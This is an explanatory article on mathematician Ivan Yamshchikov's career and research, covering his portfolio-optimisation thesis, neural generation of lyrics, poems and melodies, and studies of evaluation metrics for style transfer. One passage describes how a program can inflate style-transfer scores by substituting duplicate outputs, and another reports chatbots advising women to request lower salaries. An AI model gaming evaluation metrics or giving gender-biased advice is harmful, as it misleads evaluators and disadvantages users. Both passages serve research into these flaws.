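# Ivan Yamshchikov: career and research on language models

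## Education, doctorate and career from St Petersburg to Würzburg

Ivan Yamshchikov is a mathematician who researches language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is a professor at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt (THWS) in Bavaria and heads its artificial-intelligence institute, CAIRO. He is also co-founder and chief product officer of Pleias, a Paris company that builds language models. ICT Week's *Ivan Yamshchikov*, a speaker biography from a technology event in Uzbekistan, lists the same posts as Harbour.Space's *Ivan Yamshchikov*, the faculty page of a Barcelona school where he also teaches. The Harbour.Space page has the fullest dated list of his jobs, many of which overlap because he has held an academic post and a company post at the same time for most of his career.

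### Physics, finance and Yandex

Yamshchikov trained in physics and financial mathematics, not language. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *Optimization problem of portfolios with an illiquid asset* (Yamshchikov, 2016), lists master's degrees in theoretical and mathematical physics from St Petersburg and in financial mathematics from Halmstad in Sweden. He also presented television programmes on Petersburg's Channel 5 between 2005 and 2008.

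In July 2011 he joined Yandex, the Russian search company, as an analyst. He became a senior analyst in September 2012 and took charge of a research group for new products in November 2013. From July 2016 until he left in February 2017, he managed projects in artificial intelligence and in research and development. Harbour.Space describes this period as six years as a data analyst, which overstates its length by a few months and omits his move to project management.

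He did his doctorate while working at Yandex. From February 2013 to June 2016 he held a fellowship at the University of Applied Sciences Zittau/Görlitz, in eastern Germany, within STRIKE, a Marie Curie network for research in computational finance. The mathematician Ljudmila Bordag supervised him there, and in his thesis acknowledgements he credits her with changing his attitude to a scientific career. He received the degree from the Brandenburg University of Technology Cottbus-Senftenberg, where he defended his thesis on 25 April 2016. The examiners were Bordag, Ralf Wunderlich and Albert Shiryaev, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Ivan Yamshchikov* lists the same year, university and adviser.

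### The thesis: an asset that sells at a random moment

An asset, such as a factory or a house, is illiquid when its owner cannot turn it into cash quickly at a fair price. Yamshchikov compares two existing measures to show that illiquidity is hard to quantify. Lippman and McCall's measure is the expected wait until the sale. Hooker and Kohn's compares what the asset would bring under the best selling plan with what the owner loses by selling at once. Suppose an asset has a price of $100 today and would fetch $100.01 under the best plan, after an expected wait of a hundred years. It is extremely illiquid by the first measure but almost as liquid as cash by the second. The second measure also makes a factory look liquid when fair offers for it arrive very rarely, which contradicts common sense. He concludes that a usable model must treat both the price and the date of sale as uncertain.

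His investor holds a bank account at a fixed rate of interest, a stock tradable at any moment, and the illiquid asset, which pays dividends and whose paper value moves at random, partly in step with the stock. The investor continuously decides how much to spend and how much to keep in the stock. The aim is to maximize expected utility, a numerical measure of the satisfaction that spending brings, in which each extra euro adds less than the one before. Robert Merton had solved the problem for the bank account and the stock alone. Schwartz and Tebaldi later added an illiquid asset, but their investor sells it on a date known in advance. Yamshchikov makes that date, T, random and independent of the markets.

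A random end point is awkward to optimise over, and he removes it. Spending at time t counts only if the asset is still unsold at t. Averaging over all possible sale dates therefore multiplies the utility of spending at time t by the probability that the sale has not yet happened:

E[ ∫₀^T U(c(t)) dt ] = E[ ∫₀^∞ P(T > t) · U(c(t)) dt ]

Here c(t) is the rate of spending, U is the utility function and E is the expected value. The horizon is random on the left side and infinite on the right, where the weight P(T > t), called the survival function, accounts for all the uncertainty about the sale. Merton had mentioned the equivalence in passing. Yamshchikov writes out the derivation, assuming that the survival function times expected utility approaches zero over time.

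The simplest case is a sale that is equally likely in every short interval, however long the owner has waited. The sale time then has an exponential distribution, and the weight is e^(−κt), where κ is the rate of sale. With κ at 0.5 a year, the average wait is two years. Spending one year from now gets a weight of about 61 per cent, and spending five years from now gets about 8 per cent. Economists use the same factor to describe impatience. The prospect of a sale gives this investor, who is not impatient, the same optimal plan as someone who discounts the future at the rate κ.

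To find that plan, Yamshchikov uses the value function V(t, l, h), the most utility the investor can expect from time t onwards with liquid wealth l and an illiquid asset of paper value h. It satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a partial differential equation in three variables. Such equations are hard to solve even numerically, so it helps to reduce the number of variables.

The thesis uses symmetries to simplify the equation. A symmetry of an equation is a change of variables that turns every solution into another solution, and the nineteenth-century mathematician Sophus Lie devised a systematic way to find them. For any distribution of sale times, the thesis gives a three-dimensional algebra of symmetries, apart from an infinite family that comes from a simpler, linear equation. One symmetry in the algebra scales liquid and illiquid wealth together, so that, after a correction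 to V, only the ratio z = l/h and time t matter. The algebra has a fourth dimension, a shift in time, if and only if the sale time is exponential. In that case, an asset that has waited five years is as likely to sell next month as one that came on the market yesterday, so the passing of time only shrinks V by the factor e^(−κt). Time then drops out too, leaving an ordinary differential equation in z. When utility is logarithmic, the solution v of this equation gives the optimal spending rate, h/v′(z).

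Bordag and Yamshchikov had published the symmetry result some months before the defence, in *Optimization problem for a portfolio with an illiquid asset* (2015). They object there that earlier authors had used substitutions of this kind without saying how they found them. Lie's method gives the complete list of substitutions that come from the equation's symmetries, and a proof that no other distribution of sale times has the extra symmetry. For HARA utility functions, a standard class, a computer package produced 137 equations that any symmetry must satisfy. For logarithmic utility, the thesis gives 130. Most were trivial, but no software they knew of could solve the whole system, so they worked through it by hand.

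When the illiquid asset is a tiny part of total wealth, an investor with logarithmic utility should follow Merton's older rule, spending liquid wealth at the rate κ and keeping a fixed share of it in the stock. As the illiquid part grows, the investor should hold less stock. In Yamshchikov's numerical example, the difference from Merton's rule is already visible once the illiquid asset exceeds 5 per cent of the portfolio. That threshold shouldn't be read as a general rule, because it comes from a single set of parameters, with a correlation of 0.4 between the asset and the stock.

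He also treats a more realistic case, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of a sale can peak some time after the asset goes on the market. The problem then still depends on time, but it has a unique solution. His general existence theorem requires the probability that the asset is still unsold to fall at least exponentially fast, so it does not cover assets with a small but persistent chance of staying unsold for decades.

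The objective is a more serious restriction, because the integral stops at the sale and leaves out any value from what the investor does with the proceeds. This suits one of his motivating examples, an estate whose manager sells the property and immediately divides the cash among the heirs. It is much less suitable for an owner who hopes to retire on the sale of a factory.

### Leipzig and ABBYY in parallel

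In February 2017, the month he left Yandex, Yamshchikov became a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, where he stayed until March 2021. His work turned to language there, and early results included poems and music he generated with Alexey Tikhonov. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment, and so can write text. Developers also measure the size of their training data in tokens. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks.

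For most of his time in Leipzig, from February 2018 to November 2020, he also worked as "AI evangelist" at ABBYY, a company whose software turns scanned pages and photographed documents into text that a computer can search and process. The ABBYY job fell entirely within the Leipzig one, though short biographies list them one after the other, as three years and four years, which can make them look consecutive. ICT.Moscow's *Former AI evangelist at ABBYY Ivan Yamshchikov became Chief Strategy Officer* (2020) confirms that he was still a researcher at the Max Planck Institute when he left ABBYY, and that he was combining research with work for technology companies.

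In the software business, an "evangelist" is an employee who explains a technology to people who might use it, typically through talks, articles and meetings with customers. The job combines elements of research and marketing. The document-recognition company's work was close to his own field, since software that has recognised the letters on a contract still has to interpret the words. It is unclear from the title alone how he divided his time between public speaking and work on the products.

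He then joined SkillFactory, a Russian school for data science and programming, as director of strategy. Harbour.Space dates the move to November 2020, and ICT.Moscow reported it on 7 December. He called the school the leader in data-science training and said he wanted to make it the best in Russia in analytics and programming too. Harbour.Space still lists the post as current.

### St Petersburg again, Toloka and Lisbon

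From January 2021 to July 2022 he was an associate professor at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg and head of LEYA, a laboratory he had founded for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Harbour.Space's list of his jobs puts LEYA under Yandex, but the biography on the same page and THWS's *New professor* (2023) both place it at the Higher School of Economics. A joint arrangement between the two institutions would explain both entries. The Higher School of Economics is the safer answer for the academic affiliation.

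Yamshchikov has been an invited associate professor at ISEG, the Lisbon School of Economics and Management, since September 2021. From June 2022 to March 2023 he also had a second stay at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig, which many accounts of his career leave out.

In 2022 he also began working for Toloka, a company that organises people to label data and check AI systems' answers, and he stayed until December 2024. Harbour.Space calls him head of ecosystem strategy, while *Ivan Yamshchikov*, an undated author's note on KDnuggets, describes him as leader of the "Data Advocates" team. These may be two names for one job or two successive jobs.

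### Würzburg

Yamshchikov began teaching at THWS on 15 March 2023, with courses on machine learning and on entrepreneurship for engineers, and his research professorship began in June. Sources give either date as his start there. THWS announced the chair as a professorship in natural language processing, while KDnuggets gives its subject as "Semantic Data Processing and Cognitive Computing".

According to the announcement, his research falls into three areas. The first is style and meaning in text, including ways to measure whether two sentences mean the same thing. The second is computational creativity, or programs that produce music, poems and stories. The third applies language processing and data analysis to social questions and the humanities, with projects ranging from the authorship of ancient Greek documents to the rehabilitation of homeless people. In 2023 he also published a paper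 on cryptocurrencies with Vladyslav Koltun of the University of Lisbon, continuing his interest in finance.

In October 2024 he became head of CAIRO, taking over from Magda Gregorova, who had led the institute for two and a half years. The institute trains students in a master's programme on artificial intelligence and runs projects with companies in the region. A master's thesis he supervised there won an innovation award from a foundation of the engineering company Schaeffler, according to THWS's *MAI-Absolvent Marius Oechslein mit Innovation Award der Schaeffler FAG Stiftung ausgezeichnet*.

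He works for Pleias alongside his professorship. The Harbour.Space page lists him as chief scientific officer from February 2024 to October 2025 and as chief product officer from October 2024 onwards. Either he held both titles for a year or one of the two October dates has the wrong year. An error in the year could mean that he moved directly from the first role to the second in October 2024, but nothing else in the list settles the question.

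### Speaking about AI in public

Soon after he arrived in Würzburg, THWS publicised his position paper on what language models lack in storytelling. His most widely reported remark came two years later and was about chatbot advice on what salary to ask for.

TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Yamshchikov's research group. The group gave five popular language models user profiles and asked each model to suggest a target salary for a coming negotiation. The profiles matched in education, experience and job, and differed only in gender. For one pair of profiles, OpenAI's o3, which the company has since replaced, advised the woman to ask for $280,000 and the man for $400,000. Yamshchikov told TNW that "the difference in the prompts is two letters", while the answers differed by $120,000 a year.

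The line describes one example. Across the study, the gap was widest in law and medicine, smaller in business administration and engineering, and close to zero in the social sciences. When the group asked for advice on careers, goals and behaviour, the answers also changed with the user's gender. A gap that varies between professions is harder to correct than a uniform one, because a developer who checks only a few occupations could miss it.

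The researchers did not think technical fixes would be enough. TNW reports that they asked for clear ethical standards, independent review and more openness about how companies develop and deploy these models. Their demands concern discrimination by products already in use.

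## Generating poems and music with Alexey Tikhonov

Yamshchikov did his early language research with Alexey Tikhonov, a computer scientist then at Yandex in Berlin. Between 2016 and 2020 they generated song lyrics, poems and melodies, mostly with neural networks far smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the output resembles the examples. In those years such a program could produce a striking line, but usually among a lot of nonsense, so someone had to pick out the good parts. This makes the work hard to judge, because the quality of a verse may be due as much to the person who picked it as to the program.

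### Two albums

Yamshchikov and Tikhonov began collaborating in Moscow in 2016, when Tikhonov showed Yamshchikov some experiments with recurrent neural networks, which process text one step at a time. That year they released *404*, a Russian-language mini-album by "Neural Defence". The name and lyrics imitate Civil Defence, the punk band of the Siberian singer Yegor Letov. In *Neurona. How we generated four new Kurt Cobain songs with RNN*, Yamshchikov (2018) reports an audience of 300,000 people in the first week. The response persuaded them to try English, and in 2017 they released four songs in the style of Nirvana's Kurt Cobain under the name Neurona. According to Bird in Flight's *A Neural Network Records Songs in the Style of Kurt Cobain* (2017), they invited the American singer Rob Carrol to perform them because his voice resembles Cobain's. The same article lists 13 songs on the Russian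 album.

The network produced only the raw lyrics. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov explain in *I Feel You*, a 2018 conference paper, that it generated text in bulk and a person cherry-picked the final lines. One line that caught their attention was "A god, who's always welcome to Iraq!" Cobain died in 1994, nine years before the American invasion, but the network had learned from a huge collection of lyrics, not only Nirvana's. They liked the line because they felt sure that Cobain would have sung about the war had he lived, though they acknowledge that people read such meaning into the text.

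The choice of writer to imitate also helped. In a Facebook post quoted by Bird in Flight, Yamshchikov explained that the network did well with authors who wrote disconnected narratives or worked with the absurd. Listeners who expect a Letov song to be disjointed will not count disjointedness as a fault in the network's imitation. Letov was a shrewd choice for an album, but this makes the album weak evidence of how well the network could write.

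### How the poetry model worked

In *Guess Who?*, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018) set out to measure the imitation properly. Their poetry generator is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. LSTMs were standard for text before transformers, the design behind today's language models. At each step, the LSTM takes in one word, updates a list of 512 numbers that summarises the text so far, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a poem, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, feeds it back in and repeats.

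Researchers usually made such a network write like Shakespeare by setting the summary to a Shakespeare-specific value before the first word. But each new word overwrites part of the summary, so the effect of that setting fades as the poem gets longer. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov instead fed in the author's identity at every word, as another list of numbers learned in training.

They also changed how the network represents words. A language model normally stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects how people use the word. The poetry model adds two more lists, one from a small LSTM that processes the word's letters in both directions and one from a similar LSTM that processes its sounds, written in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Spelling is a poor guide to rhyme in English, where "rough" and "though" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme.

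The English training set held 110,000 texts by 19,000 authors, and the Russian one 330,000 texts by 1,700 authors. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov wanted the network to imitate a single poet, but they reasoned that one poet's work is too small to teach it the language. It would instead learn the language from all the authors and the style from that poet.

### Automatic scores

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a machine-written text shares with a reference text. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov gave the model the first line of a real quatrain, let it write the other three, and compared its lines with the poet's.

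The full model scored 29.5 per cent. A plain LSTM, with no information about the author, letters or sounds, scored 29.0 per cent, and adding the author alone raised that to 29.3. Words drawn at random in proportion to their frequency scored 24.7 per cent. Learning word order therefore gained the plain LSTM 4.3 points, and the paper's two innovations together added another half point. The scores have no error margins, so the half point may well be noise. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov later demanded that their whole field report error margins.

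A second comparison better supports training on everybody. A model trained on one author scored 33.0 per cent on that author's verse, against 37.3 for the model trained on the whole collection. On verse by a mixture of authors, the single-author model scored 19.0 and the full model 37.6. Oddly, the full model had scored only 29.5 in the first comparison, and Tikhonov and Yamshchikov do not explain the difference. BLEU is also a strange test for poetry, because two good poets who start from the same line will not write the same next three lines.

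Their other automatic measure was cross-entropy, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text; lower is better. For a text of N words it is

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives each correct word a chance of one in eight scores 3, and a model that gives it one in two scores 1.

All three versions of the poetry model reached about the same cross-entropy in training, so the measure did not distinguish them. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov then used cross-entropy to compare the generated verse with the work of real authors. They built a simple model of each author from three-word sequences and checked how well it predicted the verse. In Russian, all five imitations were closest to the author they imitated. In English, five of seven were, but the imitation Shakespeare was closest to Lewis Carroll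 and the imitation Poe to Oscar Wilde. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov attribute the two mismatches to the large amount of twentieth-century text in the training data.

This measure is questionable because it rates the imitations as closer to the originals than genuine samples are to one another. The imitation Wilde scored 18.4 against Wilde's own texts, while samples of genuine Wilde scored 27.3 against one another. For Shakespeare, the scores were 19.0 for the imitation and 23.4 for the original. The network probably favours common phrases, which any model built on word counts can easily predict.

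### Readers' guesses

In the English survey, 140 fluent speakers read 16 quatrains, two genuine and two generated for each of Shakespeare, Carroll, Bob Marley and the British band Muse. They attributed each quatrain to one of the four or to a neural network, so a random guess had a 20 per cent chance of being right. A similar survey of 178 people used Letov, the Russian poets Alexander Pushkin and Sergey Esenin, and the rock singer Zemfira.

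| Writer | Imitation credited to the writer | Genuine verse credited to the writer | Imitation credited to a network | Genuine verse credited to a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 37% | 46% | 30% | 30% |
| Carroll | 7% | 20% | 41% | 32% |
| Marley | 47% | 40% | 29% | 24% |
| Muse | 34% | 39% | 39% | 20% |
| Pushkin | 31% | 62% | 44% | 23% |
| Esenin | 61% | 56% | 29% | 29% |
| Letov | 40% | 61% | 51% | 35% |
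| Zemfira | 40% | 58% | 41% | 31% |

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov conclude that when readers recognise an author's work about twice as often as chance, they attribute an imitation to that author as often as they do the original. This doesn't apply to Carroll, whom readers identified no better than by guessing. It roughly holds for the other English writers. Readers attributed the imitation of Marley to him more often than his own work, while the imitations of Muse and Shakespeare trailed the originals by five and nine points.

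In Russian, this holds only for Esenin. Readers credited Pushkin with his own verse twice as often as with the imitation, and for Letov and Zemfira the gap is about 20 points. Readers of the Russian verses recognised the genuine writers far more reliably, so the safer conclusion is that the imitations passed best with people who knew the original only moderately well. This is still tentative, because each English figure rests on two quatrains, and one lucky verse could change it a lot.

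People had also filtered the generated verses for mistakes before survey participants read them, while the automatic scores used unfiltered output. The survey results therefore reflected human filtering as well as the network's writing. Some of the network's success may also have come from copying. One imitation of Marley in the paper ends with "ain't no sunshine when she's gone", the opening line of a 1971 song by Bill Withers. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov cite the line's double negative as a sign that the model had captured Marley's syntax.

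### Melodies from VRASH

Each note in a tune depends on earlier ones, sometimes distant ones, much as words do in a sentence. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov (2017) proposed VRASH, a network for generating melodies, in *Music Generation with Variational Recurrent Autoencoder Supported by History*. It builds on the autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses a whole melody into a short list of numbers and whose second half tries to rebuild the melody from that list. In a variational autoencoder, training adds random noise to the list, so the second half learns to turn nearby lists into plausible melodies too. A user can then pick a new list and get a new tune. In VRASH, the second half also receives the notes it has already written, so the list can carry the overall shape while the recent notes keep the tune continuous.

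The training data came from four gigabytes of MIDI files, which store music as instructions for notes. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov split the files into separate tracks, shifted each to the same middle octave and measured its pauses relative to its median pause. They dropped tracks with more than 11 different pause lengths and very repetitive ones, such as a house music bass line on a single note. Over 15,000 tracks remained. The data left out how hard a player strikes each note, which matters a good deal in performance.

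VRASH reached a cross-entropy of 2.11, against 2.34 for an ordinary language model trained to predict the next note. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov call this "only marginally better". Their stronger claim, based on their own listening, is that VRASH produced interesting rhythms and melodies more often than the alternatives. They write that a comparison with enough outside listeners would have gone beyond what the research set out to do.

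They did check one property of the music numerically. Mutual information measures how much knowing one note tells you about another:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

It is zero when the two notes are independent. In real music it declines slowly as the notes get further apart. In VRASH's Bach-style tracks it stayed higher than in real music, which fits listeners' description of them as harmonious but "mechanistic". The jazz-style tracks, which listeners found more human, came closest to the real curve, although the connection between distant notes faded too fast.

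The filter complicates this comparison. To remove dull or off-beat output, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov had people rate over 1,000 tracks from 1 to 5, counted a 4 or 5 as acceptable, and trained a classifier to predict which tracks were acceptable. Its inputs were mostly measures of variety in pitch and note length, over the whole track and over stretches of 8 to 128 notes. In tests it found between 74 and 87 per cent of the good tracks. For a continuous stream of pleasant music, keeping out bad tracks matters more, since the network can always generate more candidates. The two researchers also say this, and suggest stricter hand-written rules for that purpose. The filter was trained on Bach-style music and noticeably changed the mutual information of the jazz. All the Bach-style tracks in the comparison had passed through it, so part of their mechanical quality may come from the filter.

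VRASH's music was performed publicly in May 2017 at Yet Another Conference in Moscow. The network generated melodies in the style of Alexander Scriabin and, as with the lyrics, a person worked on the output before the public heard it. The artist Maria Chernova selected and orchestrated the melodies, and Petr Theremin led the performance before about two thousand people. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov focus on the two musicians, who described a "meaningful, personal interaction with another entity", rather than on whether the piece resembled Scriabin. They take this as support for a wider argument that people usually want predictable results from a machine, but an artist may get more from one that surprises them. To illustrate this, they built a map of the training music that a user can move around while the network composes a new track for each position.

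By 2018 Tikhonov and Yamshchikov had turned the pastime into a small business called Creaited Labs. They generated lounge music for coffee breaks and a jazz track for a bourbon brand, and were testing a product that tailored advertising texts to individual customers.

### A diary without an editor

*Paranoid Transformer* (Agafonova, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, 2020) describes the next step, a program that writes the diary of a mad narrator without a human editor. Yana Agafonova was at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg. Tikhonov probably built the program. It began as an entry for the 2019 National Novel Generation Month, an online event for computer-written novels. The entry on GitHub links to his account and describes building the program in the first person singular.

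The system generates text with an early GPT model from OpenAI, pretrained on about 10,000 books. The team trained it further on cyberpunk fiction, crypto-anarchist manifestos, Kafka, Rumi, film subtitles and several thousand quotations and fortune-cookie messages. Each text was labeled as short or long and as cyber-themed or other. The team then asked for short cyber-themed texts. The training data contained almost none of these except a few nerd jokes, so the model had to combine the brevity of texts like the fortune-cookie messages with the vocabulary of texts like the manifestos.

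Simple rules then filtered out invented words, repeated words and bad punctuation. A second network, which the team calls the critic, chose among the remaining pieces. To train it, the team had marked 1,000 pieces as good or bad, rejecting ungrammatical or dull ones and favouring disturbing and aphoristic ones. Finally, a handwriting program rendered the text, with shakier writing for more emotional sentences. The team was tempted to adopt one entry, "copyrighted protein fiction may be deemed speculative propaganda," as the project's motto.

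Nobody edited the diary afterwards, but human taste had already shaped it through those 1,000 labels, which the authors call profoundly subjective.

They argue that training pulls a language model towards the most likely continuation, the centre of the distribution, while creative work lies in the tails, so they deliberately pushed the model away from the average. Distance from the average can't be enough, though, because random words are even further from it. To explain how such unusual text can still have meaning, they draw on reader-response theory, in which the meaning of a text arises in the reader's mind. Someone who takes the diary for the notes of a mad poet will work to find sense in it and will forgive its grammar. This argument develops Yamshchikov's earlier remark about absurdist songwriters into a theory. It leaves readers to decide whether the project succeeds, but the paper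 reports no test with readers.

### Haiku from newer models

Later researchers have tested readers on poems by much stronger models. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) asked 144 students at Japanese universities to judge haiku by six language models, mixed with human haiku that had won contest prizes. Each student read 12 poems, half of them by one model, and decided whether a person or an AI had written each.

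Students were right 49 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is about chance, and 67 per cent of the time with a Japanese version of LLaMA-2, a much smaller and older model. They took GPT-5's haiku for human work in 53 per cent of cases and the prize-winning haiku in 52 per cent. In the LLaMA-2 test, they took the model's haiku for human work in 35 per cent of cases and the prize-winning ones in 69 per cent. In a rough comparison with the surveys of 2018, GPT-5 achieved the parity that Tikhonov and Yamshchikov had claimed for their model, while LLaMA-2 fell about as far short as the imitation Pushkin. The task was easier than in 2018, because the haiku only had to pass for human work, not for the work of a particular poet. Oddi and colleagues also screened the generated poems, but for form, requiring the traditional 5-7-5 pattern and a word for the season.

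The students rated every poem for qualities such as fluency, coherence and how much they liked it. These ratings predicted fairly well whether a student would think a person had written the poem, but hardly at all whether the student was right. Students gave higher marks to poems they believed were written by a person, regardless of who wrote them. Because they gave their ratings and verdicts together, the study cannot show whether this belief made them like a poem more or liking the poem led them to the belief.

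## Testing measures of style, meaning and storytelling

The automatic scores for the generated poems were hard to interpret, and from 2018 Tikhonov and Yamshchikov studied such scores as a separate topic. They began with style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style, such as formal instead of informal, while keeping its meaning. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) lists practical uses such as making emails more polite, adapting a text for younger readers and disguising the author of a political comment.

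### Accuracy against overlap

Researchers usually gave a style-transfer program two scores. To score style, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and counted how many rewritten sentences it put in the target category. To score meaning, they calculated BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, between each input and its rewrite. Most of them worked with short Yelp reviews, where "style" meant whether a review was positive or negative.

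Suppose a program has to make "the food was good" negative. If it copies the sentence, the overlap is perfect but the style hasn't changed. If it writes "the food was bad", it keeps three of the four words and two of the three word pairs, and the classifier labels the sentence negative. Both scores are fairly high, even though the sentence now means the opposite of what the customer wrote. "I wouldn't eat there again" would also be classified as negative, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no words with the input.

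In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) examined how reliable these scores are. Yamshchikov shared equal credit with Tikhonov and Shibaev. The team built three variants of an existing autoencoder, the design behind VRASH. The autoencoder attaches a code for the desired style to the list of numbers representing a sentence, then writes a new sentence from both. The first variant adds a second network that predicts the style from the list, and training penalises the list when the prediction is correct. The second feeds the new sentence back in and checks that its list stays close to the original one. The third does both.

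They trained each of these models from scratch five times, along with a competing model whose code was public. Between runs of the same model, accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points and BLEU by up to 8 points. The error margins of several competing models overlapped, so a team that reported a single run could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement. Higher accuracy also tended to come with lower BLEU, even between runs of the same model, because each word a program changes to raise its accuracy reduces the overlap that BLEU measures.

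The team then showed how a program can cheat on these measures. It can run its own classifier on a batch of rewritten sentences, discard those in the wrong style and replace each with a copy of a successful sentence from the same batch, choosing the one with the highest BLEU for that input. The replacement might have a different meaning, such as praise for the soup where the input was a complaint about parking. Measured accuracy rises to 100 per cent, while BLEU stays within its error margin.

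To address this, they calculated BLEU between the program's output and human rewrites of the same reviews, since these combine the new style with the old content. Their three variants scored better than the earlier systems on this measure. They acknowledged that the duplicates trick also raises this score, and recommended using the measure alongside the usual two.

Pang found that copying the input also scores well when output is compared with human rewrites. On 1,000 Yelp sentences, the unchanged input had a BLEU of 31.4 against the human rewrites, compared with 22.5 for the best program, presumably because the human writers had changed only a few words. The classifier put only 2.4 per cent of the unchanged sentences in the target style. Comparison with human rewrites is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy score, which brings back the trade-off between the two.

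None of these scores directly measures grammar. Tikhonov and colleagues list "i dumb their flavored coffee" among their successful outputs, as a negative version of "i love their flavored coffee". Their failures include "good drinks, and good company", which became "9:30 drinks, and 9:30 company".

Few researchers took up the advice about repeated runs. In *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 89 papers from leading conferences and found only five that reported more than one run. They cite the 2019 experiments as a reason to report several. Some of the 89 papers came out before those experiments, so the count slightly overstates how many researchers ignored the advice.

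### Which measures agree with people

In *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020), Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues looked for a better measure of meaning. More than 300 native English speakers rated 14,000 pairs of sentences from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning, with at least three people rating each pair. The researchers then compared these ratings with 13 automatic measures.

The pairs came from 14 collections of 1,000 each. Seven collections held related sentences, such as one verse in two Bible translations, a formal and an informal version of the same remark, or a Yelp review with its sentiment reversed. The other seven held sentences that the team had paired at random, to find out what each measure gives when two sentences have nothing in common. The team set a minimum requirement for any measure of similarity M:

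M(random pairs) ≤ M(style transfer) and M(random pairs) ≤ M(paraphrases)

Two of the 13 measures failed, both ranking a collection of genuine paraphrases 13th out of 14. These two measures combine the embeddings of each sentence's words into one list of numbers and then compare the lists.

Word Mover's Distance came closest to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for BLEU, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It treats the embeddings as points in space and finds the shortest total distance that the words of one sentence must travel to reach the words of the other, so "tasty dinner" can be close to "good meal" even though they share no words.

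| Sentence pairs | Human rating (1–5) | BLEU (higher is closer) | Word Mover's Distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and informal versions | 3.83 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase collection | 3.60 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Bible translations | 3.54 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Yelp reviews, sentiment reversed | 2.68 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Yelp reviews, random pairs | 2.14 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

BLEU barely separates the paraphrase collection from random pairs, although people rated those paraphrases slightly closer in meaning than the Bible translations. People rated the reversed Yelp reviews the least similar of the seven related collections, but all 13 measures wrongly ranked them higher. A measure that compares only nouns put them first, no doubt because a reversed review still mentions the same food and waiters. The low human ratings support Tikhonov and Yamshchikov's 2018 argument that readers treat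 sentiment as part of a text's meaning. If so, much of the research on "style transfer" had been measuring how well programs change a text's meaning.

BLEU did have one strength. The team calculated how much each measure varies on random pairs, as a share of its whole range:

V = (highest random average − lowest random average) / (highest average − lowest average)

For the human ratings, this ratio is (2.32 − 1.95) / (3.83 − 1.95), or about 20 per cent. It is 12.3 per cent for Word Mover's Distance and only 0.2 per cent for BLEU, so BLEU is very consistent in scoring sentences that have nothing in common.

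Yamshchikov and colleagues concluded that no measure matched human judgement and that Word Mover's Distance was the best available. That may overrate it, because the correlation of 0.92 compares the averages of 14 collections, half of them random, so any measure that separates related sentences from unrelated ones will do well. The correlation falls below 0.1 for both Word Mover's Distance and BLEU when recalculated from the published averages of the seven related collections alone. Seven averages are too few to settle the matter, and the Yelp reviews pull the figure down, but the study gives little reason to trust either measure to distinguish a good rewrite from a slightly worse one.

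Ostheimer and colleagues raised another objection in 2023, that the correlations came from existing datasets rather than the output of style-transfer programs. Programs make mistakes that people don't, such as "9:30 company", and a measure that works on fluent sentences may fail on them. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues had already tested measures on the output of five systems in each of four languages in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021). For meaning they recommended chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters. It had reached 0.90 in the earlier study, almost level with Word Mover's Distance, so the two teams disagree less than their recommendations suggest. However, Briakou and colleagues tested only changes of formality, and their result may not carry over to other styles.

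### What a program needs to tell a story

Stories are even harder to score reliably than rewritten sentences. In *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?*, a position paper with no experiments, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov (2022) argued that the field lacked the data, evaluation methods and concepts to work on storytelling. They thought the problem mattered well beyond literature, because writing a story tests whether a program can connect causes with effects. They also argued that people remember stories better than facts, so a program that handles only facts will be awkward to talk to.

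They considered data the least serious gap. Researchers already had 50,000 five-sentence stories and about 113,000 plot summaries from the English Wikipedia. Tikhonov, Yamshchikov and a colleague had added StoryDB, a collection in 42 languages. But long stories were scarce, most collections were in English, and few had human labels for structure or quality.

Yamshchikov and Tikhonov drew on a review of 23 papers about text generation and sorted the evaluation criteria into five groups. Thirteen papers assessed fluency, 12 the match with a topic, style or genre, 11 emotional effect, 10 coherence and 7 novelty. Software could check fluency and genre, but only on short passages. The other criteria needed human judges, who could easily interpret the question differently. A fantasy novel may contradict everything a reader knows about the world and still be coherent by its own rules. They concluded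 that researchers could not even explain to a person how to evaluate a narrative. Literary scholars' theories of plot did not help much, because they were either too subjective for consistent labelling or too detailed for a whole story.

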